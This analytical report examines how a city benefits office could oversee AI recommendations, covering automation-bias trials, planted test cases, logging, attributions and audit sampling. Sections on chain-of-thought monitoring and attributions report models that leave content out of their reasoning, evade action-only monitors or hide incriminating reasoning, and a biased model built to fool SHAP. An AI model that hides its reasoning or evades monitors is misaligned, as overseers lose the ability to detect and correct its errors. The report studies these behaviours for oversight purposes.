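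*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) adds three items to the list: the reasons for rejections, staff training and the handling of exceptions. It warns that a high correction rate is not necessarily a sign of good oversight and recommends reading individual cases alongside the figures. It also recommends that organisations verify that a different person re-examines a decision when someone objects to it.

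*EduPanel (2026)* shows why a high correction rate can mislead. Experts reviewing an AI's ratings of teaching videos disagreed with 44 percent of the ratings that contained planted errors and 10 percent of the correct ones. If the city's caseworkers objected at the same rates to 5,000 wrong and 95,000 correct recommendations, they would object to 2,200 of the wrong ones and 9,500 of the correct ones. Turning every objection into an override would raise the number of wrong decisions from 5,000 to 12,300. An objection should therefore lead to a closer look at the file before anyone reverses the recommendation.

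The experts also rarely acted on their doubts. They revised their own ratings 21 percent of the time when the AI's rating contained a planted error, and 17 percent of the time when it was correct. A log of final decisions would not have shown most of the errors they noticed. A button that lets caseworkers mark a recommendation as doubtful, even if they accept it, would record some of these doubts.

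### Recruiters, lenders and a biased adviser

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each made twelve choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and played a game in which they could repay borrowed money or keep it. The professionals' pay depended on how well an applicant they chose had done.

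Of these professionals, 460 decided alone. Another 474 saw recommendations from a "fair" model that did not use gender or nationality, and 477 saw recommendations from a "generic" model that used both. The generic model strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants about this and warned that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

Despite the warning, participants followed the generic model as readily as the fair one. Those who decided without a model favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair model, while the generic model led participants to discriminate against women and against Italians.

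Yet even when a model graded one applicant two points higher than the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow AI advice, rather than automation bias. The model's bias still affected the results, although a manager who saw people reject so many strong recommendations would probably conclude that oversight was vigorous.

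The experiment also shows a problem with judging overrides by their outcomes. In the researchers' tests, the generic hiring model predicted performance correctly 91.3 percent of the time and the fair one 84.5 percent. An organisation that counted an override as right only if the applicant later performed well could teach its staff to trust the generic model, even though it discriminates, so the organisation also has to compare final decisions across groups.

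The stakes were only a few euros, and participants got no feedback on their choices. In interviews, some asked for clearer guidance on when to override. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends providing such guidance, monitoring outcomes continuously, and giving decision-makers data on their own performance.

### Doctors with faulty advice

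*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025. The 44 doctors, all from Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

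Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9 percent for the quality of their reasoning, and those given the faulty set scored 73.3 percent. The adjusted difference was 14 points (95 percent confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5 percent of cases in the first group and 76.1 percent in the second. About 70 percent of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

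If the three sound recommendations helped both groups equally, the whole loss came from the three faulty ones, about 28 points on those cases. But the trial had no group without AI, so some of the difference may exist because good advice helped the control group rather than because bad advice misled the others. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) defines over-reliance as following AI advice on a problem that the person would have solved better alone, and the trial cannot show whether that happened. The trial does show that a training certificate is weak evidence that a reviewer will catch errors.

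*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a remedy in a later trial. In it, 72 doctors worked on six cases with ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations were again faulty. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on the average judgment of three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher, with an interval from 1.4 to 13.9. Such a rating could help the city's caseworkers if the other models read the payslips independently. If they all relied on the same faulty register extract, they could rate the cleaner's flag green.

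### Oversight in everyday work

There is less evidence from real workplaces. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, note that most empirical research uses controlled and largely artificial tasks. They interviewed 17 software developers who regularly use coding agents, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers set limits before an agent started, planned the task with it, watched it work and reviewed the result. Because agent-written code was hard to review, some treated passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct. The researchers conclude that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight.

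Interviews with these developers suggest that a log of final approvals would omit much of their useful work, such as the limits they set in advance. The interviews cannot show how many errors the developers missed.

In four workshops, Faas and colleagues watched specialists in psychology and computer science oversee an AI that had graded two exercises with 41 answers each. The specialists had 20 minutes, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for points the AI had awarded without justification, or to concentrate on borderline cases. For the same reason, a benefits office could give its caseworkers fewer files to check thoroughly.

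Adding a person to an AI system doesn't reliably improve its performance. *READY or Not* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. The paper therefore treats the success rate of human review as something to measure, or at least to state as an assumption.

### Compliance by checklist or by experiment

Langer and colleagues describe two ways to test whether an organisation complies with Article 14. The first is a checklist, which an auditor uses to verify that overseers have had training and been told about automation bias, and that the system has a stop button. This is cheap, and auditors know how to do it. The second is an experiment in which researchers count how many faulty outputs overseers detect and correctly override while working with the system for a set period.

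Someone can always add another item to a checklist, such as a skill or a limit on working hours. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes many questions, among them whether overseers can correct parsing errors and adjust rankings, and how the system logs their overrides. A poor answer to any of these would reveal a real weakness, but the cleaner's caseworker could have worked in an office with good answers to all of them.

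Supporters of checklists have fair objections to experiments. Experiments need specialists in psychology or user research, whom a small company may not have. A result from a hospital may not apply to a benefits office, and nobody has settled how often to repeat a test when the software or the staff change. When a test measures fairness, there may be no agreed correct answer to score people against. Langer and colleagues also warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could pass as compliant, since an organisation can always justify its choices afterwards.

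They suggest combining the methods, for example by adding an experiment when a checklist gives an unclear result. Experimenting only in those cases would miss some of the worst ones. The doctors in Pakistan had the training and were free to ignore ChatGPT, so a checklist could have given them a clear pass. A better rule is to use the checklist to rule out hopeless arrangements and to run at least a small experiment on the rest.

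Such an experiment need not be expensive. The city could mix 100 closed cases with known errors into a set of sound ones. If caseworkers caught 44 of the errors, their true recall would probably be between 34 and 54 percent, precise enough to refute the claim that review catches nearly everything. The weakness is that people try harder when they know they are being tested.

### Fictional weapons in real luggage

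Airports test screeners with threat image projection, in which software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The screener sees a single image and decides whether to raise the alarm. If the screener raises it, the software discloses that the weapon was fictional and removes the picture so that the screener can examine the bag's real contents. If the screener clears the bag, the software reports the miss. It logs the result in both cases.

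Real weapons are so rare that an airport would otherwise have very little data on how many its screeners miss. The method tests screeners during ordinary shifts on images with a known answer, and gives them feedback while they still remember the image. It is also safe, because the weapon exists only on the screen.

The measured recall may still be higher than the true recall. *Counting the Bandages* cites research showing that planted defects can overstate detection, and a separate finding that people are more likely to miss targets when they are rare. Planting weapons makes them more common, and screeners may come to recognise the pictures, so the collection needs updating. The preamble to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) similarly states that aviation security measures in general need regular review as the threat evolves.

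Hunter and colleagues propose testing people who use AI with what they call a reliance drill. An investigator secretly adds a mistake to the AI's advice and observes whether the user rejects it. They compare this to the fake scam emails that companies send to their own employees. Their paper sets out a procedure and works through a hypothetical medical example, so it is still unknown whether the drills reduce errors.

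### Planting a case in a benefits office

The hardest part to copy is removing the planted case safely. If the city changed a real applicant's recommendation from "approve" to "investigate", the caseworker accepted it, and a software fault kept the change from being undone, that person could be left without rent money. Hunter and colleagues advise weighing realism against the investigator's ability to stop the drill before it does harm. That favours building the city's drill around a fictional applicant, based on a closed case with the personal details changed.

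The fictional file needs a reserved case number that the payment and letter software will refuse to process. It also needs a matching entry in a test copy of the wage register, because a missing record would show that the file is fictional. When the caseworker confirms a decision, the software should display a message revealing the test and close the file. Each evening, someone should check that the number of planted files equals the number removed. The city must keep these files out of its accuracy figures and any training data. Auditors need a list of them to explain the case numbers that have no applicant.

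Planted files make errors more common than they would otherwise be, so the test can only approximate a realistic frequency. Suppose the city has 50 caseworkers and plants 1,000 files a year, or 20 each. The share of recommendations that are wrong would rise only from 5 to 5.9 percent. But if all 1,000 files contained a duplicated back payment, and the register produced only 100 real duplicates a year, that fault would become eleven times as common and caseworkers would soon learn to look for it. The city should therefore plant many kinds of error, including wrongful approvals. At 15 minutes each, the planted files would take 250 hours of caseworkers' time a year and make real applicants wait longer.

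With 1,000 planted files, the city could estimate the whole office's recall to within about three percentage points. But 20 files are far too few to estimate one caseworker's recall. Someone who catches ten of them could have a true recall anywhere between 27 and 73 percent, so using the results to rank or dismiss people would be unreliable and unfair.

Hunter and colleagues warn that drills can make employees anxious, lead them to reject good advice, or drive them to AI tools that nobody monitors. They recommend holding a debriefing after each drill, responding to problems with a simple warning first, and moving to training only if the problem continues. The city should also tell its staff that planted files exist, without saying when they will appear, and use only errors that a caseworker could find from the documents on the screen. If most of the office misses the duplicated payment, the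 city should first change the screen to show every line of the register extract and give caseworkers enough time to read it.

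## How much to record: privacy, cost and the model's own reasoning

If the city followed all four views, each would add something to its records. Its file on the cleaner's claim would contain her payslips, a copy of her register entry, the risk score, the result of every automatic check, and the fact that caseworker 208 spent forty seconds on it without opening a document. Supporters of detailed records welcome each addition because nobody knows in advance which line an investigator will need. Critics reply that beyond some point, extra signals reveal too little to justify recording them, and can even make real failures harder to find.

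### The case for recording less

A log detailed enough to reconstruct every decision is a second copy of the city's most sensitive data. It holds the earnings, rents and sometimes the illnesses of 100,000 people a year, and a single break-in could expose them all. A landlord's lawyer or an immigration authority might also make a legal demand for entries that the city kept only to check its software. Recording less limits what the city can be made to hand over.

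Removing names from a log only partly protects the people in it. Chan and colleagues, cited by Rao and colleagues, warn that timestamps and details of an AI agent's activity could help an outsider identify its user. A neighbour who knows which week the cleaner lost her housing support could probably find her in the log from the date and amount of the hold. Personal data also restrict who may examine a log. Pratt and Tanjaya, also cited by Rao and colleagues, note that organisations may be legally unable to share activity logs without consent. A city that records everything could therefore be unable to share its log with outside researchers.

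Caseworkers lose privacy too, because the log shows when they paused and which documents they skipped. Shi and DiFranzo cite work by Chappidi and colleagues showing that record-keeping for accountability can raise concerns about surveillance and meet resistance. A caseworker who learns that managers look at review times can also defeat the measure by leaving each file open for ten minutes while he does something else. Participants in the NIST workshops called this problem Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to lose its value once people use it as a means of control.

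Storage is cheap. If each application takes up 5 megabytes, a year's applications fill 500 gigabytes, which cost €10 a month to store at 2 cents per gigabyte. Staff time costs far more. Suppose the city tests 50 signals every working day, and each test has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm. Staff then handle about 125 false alarms a year. With 500 signals they would handle 1,250, which at two hours each would occupy one and a half full-time employees. Staff could easily overlook ten real faults among that many false alarms. Some workshop participants told NIST that organisations may avoid monitoring altogether because of its cost.

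This last objection is weaker than the others, because the city can record a signal without setting an alarm on it. It could test 50 signals a day and keep the other 450 for investigators, which would save staff time but would not improve privacy. Workshop participants also thought that organisations make too little use of the data they already collect on usage, so some organisations could improve their oversight without recording anything new.

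### Data minimisation and the AI Act

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for their purpose, a principle known as data minimisation. A record too thin to explain a decision is not adequate, so it fails this requirement too. The GDPR also bars organisations from keeping data in identifiable form for longer than the purpose requires.

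The AI Act does not override the GDPR. Its logging duty gives the city a legal reason to process personal data, but Article 12 does not specify what a benefits log must contain, so the city must explain why it needs each field rather than just cite the Act. The cleaner can ask for a copy of the data the city holds about her, including log entries, so staff must be able to find those entries and protect the details of other people, such as her employer. Her right to have data erased is narrower while the law requires the city to keep it.

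Data minimisation can conflict with fairness. To find out whether the system makes more mistakes about disabled applicants, the city or its provider must know who is disabled, and the GDPR gives health data special protection. The AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions. In January 2026, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor supported in principle a proposal to widen this permission, but only for limited situations in which the bias could do sufficiently serious harm (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). Wrongly withholding a housing payment seems to meet that test.

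According to the same opinion, the Board and the European Commission were preparing joint guidelines on how the two laws fit together. MLex's *EU guidance on AI Act, GDPR interplay won't wait for amendments* reported that they would not delay the guidelines for pending changes to the legislation. In June 2026, *A view from Brussels*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, forecast a first draft soon and possibly a final version by the end of the year. Such guidelines could show cities which fields regulators consider necessary. Without them, two cities using the same software could reach opposite but defensible conclusions about storing register extracts.

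*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Act overregulates high-risk systems and places excessive demands on them, and that the 2026 amendments are more cosmetic than real because they mostly postpone the duties. This criticism is somewhat convincing for a small provider, which must meet the logging, documentation and risk-management duties at once. It is less convincing for logging alone, because the Act sets a minimum retention period but prescribes few fields. Much of the cost of an oversized log therefore comes from choices that the provider and the city made.

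### What each safeguard gives up

Several methods carry less risk than keeping a full record and preserve most, but not all, of its value.

The log could contain a reference instead of a copy. For the register extract, this would be a link to the live entry and a hash of what the lookup returned, which would keep the €3,800 out of the log. But if the register were later corrected, the hash would show only that something had changed, not what. References are safe only where the source keeps its old versions, as the city's archive of scanned payslips should.

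Separate access rights keep the record complete but show each person only part of it. Shi and DiFranzo propose views for different audiences, all linked to the same action identifier. Developers need errors and the sequence of steps, while auditors need permissions and policy versions. An affected person may need only the action, the authority behind it, the organisation responsible and a way to have it corrected. Only one of the 63 documents they examined clearly showed a way to challenge an action. Separate views do not help if a thief or a court obtains the whole record, and investigators must request another permission for every restriction added.

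The city could also keep full records of flagged cases and a random sample of the rest. If it keeps one approval in 20, it stores 4,500 full records instead of 90,000. A fault that affects 100 approvals a year would have a 99.4 percent chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) of appearing in the sample at least once. For a fault that affects 20, the chance is 64 percent. The software has to select the sample at random when each application arrives, before anyone knows the outcome. Sampling works well for finding patterns but is poorly suited to reviewing individual cases. If the city later demands money back from someone whose claim it approved, there is a 95 percent chance that the full record no longer exists.

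Aggregation replaces individual entries with summary figures. In a study of a tool for analysing chatbot use, quoted by Rao and colleagues, Tamkin and colleagues describe a "privacy vs. granularity trade-off". The choice of figure makes a big difference. Suppose ten caseworkers review equal numbers of files, nine spending 12 minutes on each and one spending 40 seconds. The team's average of almost 11 minutes hides the problem. Reporting that 10 percent of reviews took less than a minute reveals it without naming anyone. The city should also suppress figures for very small groups so that readers can't recognise individuals, but its reports will then omit errors that affect those groups.

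Fixed deletion dates limit how much a thief can take, but they can also erase evidence of harms that come to light late. A complaint or lawsuit should therefore pause deletion of the records concerned. Deleting an entry from the hash chain would leave a mismatch, so the city can store each record elsewhere and put only its hash in the chain. On the deletion date, it erases the record and keeps the hash. Incomes have only a few thousand plausible values, so someone could recover one from its hash by hashing each value in turn. To prevent this, the software should add a long random number to every record before hashing it, and erase that number along with the record.

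### The cleaner's record, field by field

If applicants have one year to challenge a decision and appeals take up to two more years, the city could adopt the following scheme. "Selected cases" are all flagged applications, all other refusals and holds, and one approval in 20.

| Field | What the city keeps | For how long | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case number, times, versions, score, rule, action | Everything, for all cases | 3 years | Investigators and auditors; the provider, without case numbers |
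| Register extract | A full copy | 3 years for selected cases, 6 months for the rest | Investigators and auditors |
| Form and payslips | A link to the case file, with a hash | 3 years | Staff who handle the case |
| Caseworker | A staff number, with the list of names stored separately | 3 years | Whoever investigates a complaint |
| Review time and documents opened | Individual entries, then team totals | 6 months, then totals only | Auditors see entries, managers see totals |
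| Language model's written reasoning | Full text, for selected cases only | 6 months | Investigators; the provider, after removal of personal details |

The applicant can ask for her own data in every row. The register extract deserves the fullest record because only that field revealed the cause of the cleaner's hold, and because the city doesn't control the original. Her payslips are just as sensitive, but the city already has them in its archive, so a second copy would add risk but no evidence.

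The scheme still fails some people. If an investigator discovers the duplicated back payments ten months after the fault began, the city can find every flagged applicant with a duplicate. It can also find people it approved in the last six months but gave too little support because of the false income. Among those it approved earlier, it can find only about one in 20 without asking the register's owner for help. Keeping every extract for three years would let the city find the rest, but it would then hold some 300,000 people's income data at any one time. A city with a history of register faults could reasonably decide that this is worth it.

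### Which facts raised the score

A one-sentence explanation of why the system flagged the cleaner might replace pages of data. It is useful only if it is faithful, meaning that it describes what actually produced the output. The city could get explanations from three sources: the scoring formula, the text the language model writes while it works, and the activity inside that model.

The usual tool for the scoring formula is feature attribution, which divides a score among the facts that went into it. A popular method, SHAP, uses the Shapley value from game theory. It adds the facts one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one changes the score. Suppose a typical applicant scores 0.20. The cleaner's income gap alone would raise this to 0.55, her varying wages alone to 0.25, and both together to 0.71.

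- Income gap: (0.35 + 0.46) ÷ 2 = 0.405
- Varying wages: (0.05 + 0.16) ÷ 2 = 0.105

The two shares add up to 0.51, the difference between 0.71 and 0.20. This attribution accurately reflects the formula but doesn't show that the income gap was an error in the register. A counterfactual explanation would have helped the cleaner more, for example that the system would have recommended approval if the register had shown €380 less. She knew about her €380 back payment, so she might have spotted the mistake herself.

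*TRACE* (Pathak, 2026) summarises known weaknesses of attributions. Slack and colleagues showed that a developer can build a biased model for which SHAP gives a harmless-looking explanation. This works because common versions of SHAP test a model on artificial variants of a case, and the model can learn to recognise these and give unbiased outputs for them. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found that LIME, which fits a simple model to random variants of a case, can explain the same prediction differently each time it runs.

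Pathak also describes a bank's fraud detector that was 98.46 percent accurate, though 23 percent of its decisions had no explanation of acceptable quality. The study's quality score combines an explanation's confidence, the agreement between SHAP and LIME, and stability over time, so it doesn't measure whether the explanation is true. Pathak also reports that the unexplained share grew by 0.8 percentage points a week for a year, which is hard to reconcile with the 23 percent figure because it would add up to about 42 points.

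Morgan (2026) proposes storing explanations at the moment of decision and watching for changes between them, but nobody has yet tested this design in a working organisation. The city gains little from it when the model is a fixed formula, because it can recalculate the attribution later if it has the inputs and the model version. A stored result is then mainly useful as proof of what staff saw at the time.

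### The reasoning that a model writes down

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. When the city's model reads a blurred payslip, its chain of thought might show that it guessed a digit, while the final output would contain only the number. The chain of thought also repeats the applicant's circumstances in free prose, which is harder to redact than a field in a table.

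At first, the evidence for monitoring a model's written reasoning looked good. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called the approach promising but imperfect, and warned that it might be fragile. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reported that it can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. In March 2026, OpenAI found that models were surprisingly bad at controlling what they wrote in their reasoning, which suggested they would also be bad at hiding things there.

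Newer models have weakened that case. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before their release, concludes that several properties on which monitoring depends are weakening. The technical report by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected. A Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), says that GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about 6 minutes for the best model tested earlier.

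Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when the researchers told them to, although they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. The study gives no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use. Relying on other signals instead is not a safe alternative, because some recent models have evaded monitors that saw only their actions.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang and colleagues, 2026) looked for the causes by measuring how well a model reasons without writing and how well it can control what it writes. Reasoning without writing improves as the underlying model gets better at predicting text, and with some changes to its architecture. Control over what the model writes can increase through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards, and through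 training on text that other models wrote. This partly reverses the March finding that further training seemed to make models worse at controlling their reasoning.

The researchers acknowledge that both measures are imperfect, because a model that could hide its reasoning may not do so. But they expect written reasoning to become less useful for monitoring as models improve. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence that text prediction and silent reasoning are linked. There is also direct evidence. In its safety report on Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI found that the model's reasoning contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than that of earlier models.

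The decline may be partly reversible. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its output. Monitoring improved in all three models whose reasoning the team had deliberately made less useful. The result is encouraging, but the faults were artificial, and it is unknown whether the method would offset the trend in the largest models. Developers would also have to be willing to use it, and Rao and colleagues cite a prediction by Baker and colleagues that companies may have to accept a "monitorability tax" of slightly weaker models or higher running costs.

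A misleading explanation can be worse than none. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the model's reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong. This is the clearest evidence that adding a signal does not always improve oversight. For example, a caseworker who reads a fluent explanation of why the register is correct may be less likely to check the payslips.

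Written reasoning is probably a weak signal for the city. A clerk can read three payslips in a few minutes, and a model that can solve problems that take a person 40 minutes, without writing out its reasoning, has little need to write anything down for such a short task. Somebody should check the file if the text mentions a guess or an unreadable page, but the city learns very little if it mentions no such problem.

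### Readings of internal activity

A language model produces large arrays of numbers, called activations, as it works. Researchers can try to read these directly, so that a monitor does not have to rely on what the model writes. In December 2026 the interpretability team at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, explained why it is turning to this kind of monitoring. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words, so more of what a monitor needs to see may never appear in the text.

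The team had hoped to explain in full how networks work, but it now favours tools that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains a similar change that a team at Google DeepMind had made a year earlier. Lindsey argues that the loss of visible reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that inspect activations directly.

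One such tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates how small changes in the activity at one layer of a network would affect its later output, and uses this to list the concepts present at that layer. The lens averages its estimates over many positions in text, and very noisy estimates at some positions distort the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, therefore group similar activity and mostly discard the groups that give poor readings. In their tests, the new version more reliably revealed the intermediate facts that a model had used. They describe the result as preliminary.

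A city could hardly store all of a model's activations. A model with 80 layers and 8,192 numbers per layer, at two bytes each, produces about 1.3 megabytes for every word or word fragment it processes. At 5,000 of these per application, that is 6.5 gigabytes, or about 650 terabytes a year, more than a thousand times the size of the rest of the log. It would make more sense for the provider to run a monitor during processing and keep only the result. If the provider also keeps the version of the model it used, it can rerun a disputed application from the stored inputs and examine the activations then, though a rerun may not match the original exactly. A provider that rents its model from another company usually can't see the activations and would have to ask that company to run the monitor.

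### Counting what each set of signals reveals

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) notes that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood. The best way to decide how much to record is to compare how many known failures a reviewer or monitor finds with fewer signals and with more.

A few comparisons of this sort suggest that the choice of signals matters more than the number of signals. In Wu and Gong's office tasks, the checker with information about what an agent had read caught more than twice as many violations as the content filter. Rao and colleagues describe an exercise by Shah and colleagues in which teams searched for a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without access failed. Neither exercise involved benefit files, and the second had only a handful of teams.

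Such a comparison needs a score that also penalises false alarms. *Monitoring monitorability*, the paper behind OpenAI's evaluations of December 2025, multiplies the share of failures a monitor catches by the share of sound cases it leaves alone. A monitor that raises an alarm every time scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that flags cases by coin toss scores 0.25. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released code for this score along with most of the test sets, so other researchers can compare signals in the same way.

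The city could run its own version on closed cases. In the invented results below, 5 percent of files contain an error and reviewers have 100 hours.

| Signals shown to reviewers | Minutes per file | Errors caught | Sound files left alone | Score | Errors found in 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score and stated reason | 5 | 30% | 98% | 0.29 | 18 |
| The same, plus the register extract | 8 | 64% | 95% | 0.61 | 24 |
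| Everything, including written reasoning | 20 | 80% | 90% | 0.72 | 12 |

The largest set of signals gets the best score, but reviewers find twice as many errors in the same time with the middle set, because they get through 750 files instead of 300. The city might therefore show reviewers the middle set by default and open the full record only after a complaint.

The comparison needs many known failures. Suppose two groups of reviewers examine the same 100 faulty files, one with a larger set of signals than the other. The group with the larger set finds 12 errors that the other group misses, and misses 4 that the other group finds. If the two sets were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 8 percent of the time. With 400 faulty files and the same proportions, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. The city's investigators clear about 2,500 wrongly flagged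 applicants a year, which is enough to compare the sets on that kind of error. Known wrongful approvals are much scarcer, because the city finds most of them only through random audits.

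## How to test whether a control works in live operation

The city can use closed cases to choose its signals, but they cannot show that a monitor was running in March or that anyone acted on its alarms. Auditors therefore ask whether a control exists, whether its design is good enough to stop or reveal the failure in question, and whether it worked over a stated period. They call the last of these operating effectiveness.

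*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of testing to the developers of the most advanced AI models. An internal audit team belongs to the organisation it examines but reports to the board instead of to the managers who run the controls. The paper cites the credit agency Equifax as a warning. In 2017 it had risk registers and written incident procedures, yet attackers exploited known security holes that it had left open.

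### What an auditor checks

Under the city's rule, for example, its payment software can withhold money only after a caseworker has signed off. An auditor confirms that this control exists by checking the setting in the live software, since the manual may describe an older version. The auditor judges the design by following one claim from the form to the payment and looking for ways around the rule, such as an overnight batch job that places holds without opening the caseworker's screen. The auditor tests a year's operation by comparing the time of each hold with the time of the signature. Software can do this for every hold because both times are in the log.

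When the evidence needs human judgment, auditors have to rely on a sample. If they check sixty holds and find no exceptions, the true exception rate could still be almost 5 percent. The dates they sample also affect what they can detect. If an update disabled the rule for three weeks in autumn, a sample of sixty holds from June would miss the failure, but sixty drawn at random from the whole year would have a 97 percent chance of including at least one from those weeks.

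Deletion dates limit what an auditor can test. The city keeps individual review times for only six months, so an auditor who comes once a year cannot check how long caseworkers spent on files in the other six months. Gomez and colleagues describe a similar problem in one of their invented audit findings, where a company's routine deletion had removed the conversations that investigators needed.

They also list example tests for each stage of a model's life. The right-hand column adapts five of them to the city.

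| Evidence | Test | Counterpart in the city |
|---|---|---|
| Model versions | Compare the cryptographic fingerprint of the model that passed the safety evaluation with that of the model in service | Confirm that scoring model 2.7 is the version the provider tested |
| Written safety framework | Find occasions on which it stopped or changed a decision | Find an update that the city postponed because of its error rate |
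| Board minutes | Look for deployments that went ahead despite unresolved safety concerns | Look for updates that went live over an auditor's objection |
| Reports of simulated attacks | Check that repairs address root causes, not just the prompts that testers used | Check that the repair covers all duplicated payments, not just those from the cleaner's employer |
| Incident reports | Check that each incident led to a suitable response | Check that the city also paid the other applicants with a duplicate |

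The fingerprint comparison shows that the right model is in service, and the check on repairs examines design. The tests of the framework, the minutes and the incident reports examine operation, but they rely on records of past decisions, which can't always show whether a control works. If a safety framework has never stopped a release, it may be useless, or the company may never have had a release worth stopping. To find out which, someone has to deliberately expose the control to a failure and see whether it responds.

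### Planting faults for an automatic monitor

Suppose the city installs a monitor that checks all 100,000 decisions a year for processing faults, such as a misread payslip or a payment counted twice. Such faults are much rarer than wrong recommendations, many of which come from poor predictions based on correct data.

The city can test this monitor with planted cases, much as it tests its caseworkers. Software doesn't get anxious or tired, so the city can plant many more cases and repeat the whole set after every update. A test has five steps:

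1. List the faults to plant, using past incidents, complaints and the ways in which each component could fail. Write down in advance which cases should trigger an alarm.
2. Build each fault into a fictional application, and add some sound applications to measure false alarms.
3. Submit the files through the public application form. Feeding them directly to the monitor would not reveal a broken connection between the monitor and the wage register.
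4. Record whether the monitor raises an alarm, how long it takes, and whether the person responsible opens it.
5. Remove the files, with the same safeguards as in the caseworkers' tests.

The fourth step can also include the stress tests Morgan proposes, which check whether alarms reach someone with authority, whether that person intervenes, and whether the system fails safely.

If the monitor catches 54 of 60 planted faults, or 90 percent, its true recall for faults like those in the test is probably between 80 and 96 percent. But it may still miss most faults of one kind. If the city planted ten faults of each of six kinds, the monitor may have caught only four of the ten duplicated payments and all 50 of the other faults. If half of all real faults were duplicated payments, it would then catch only about 70 percent of real faults. The city should therefore report the result for each kind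 of fault and weight these results by how often each kind occurs when it calculates the overall rate.

Weighting cannot account for kinds of faults that nobody planted. To learn about those, auditors have to search the decisions that the monitor did not flag.

### A random sample of unflagged decisions

In its first year, the monitor flags 2,000 decisions, and investigators find that 400 of them are faulty. One flag in five is therefore correct, but that figure doesn't show how many faults the monitor missed. To estimate that number, auditors draw 2,000 of the 98,000 unflagged decisions at random. They mix in some flagged decisions, so that nobody can tell which were flagged, and examine them all in the same way. They find two faults among the 2,000 unflagged decisions.

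- Estimated faults missed: 98,000 × (2 ÷ 2,000) = 98
- Estimated recall: 400 ÷ (400 + 98) = 80 percent

Two faults are too few to estimate the monitor's recall precisely. A sample of this size could plausibly contain two faults if the true fault rate among unflagged decisions were anywhere from 0.012 to 0.36 percent. The monitor may therefore have missed between 12 and 354 faults, and the 95 percent range for its recall is roughly 53 to 97 percent.

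Even if the sample contained no faults, the monitor could still have missed almost 150. A sample four times as large, with eight faults in it, would narrow the range to between 67 and 90 percent. But at two hours a file, checking those 8,000 files would take about nine full-time staff a year, compared with a little over two for the original sample.

When faults are this rare, the auditors' own mistakes can greatly distort the estimates. If they wrongly find fault with one in 1,000 files without faults, they will add about two faults to the sample, double the estimated number of misses and lower the estimated recall to 67 percent. A second person should re-examine every fault they find, which takes little time because there are so few.

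The city could also concentrate its audits on decisions that came close to triggering an alarm, where missed faults are probably more common, but it would still have to sample the rest properly. If 90,000 decisions were nowhere near the alarm threshold and auditors found no faults in a sample of 1,000 of them, the monitor could still have missed up to about 270 faults among them.

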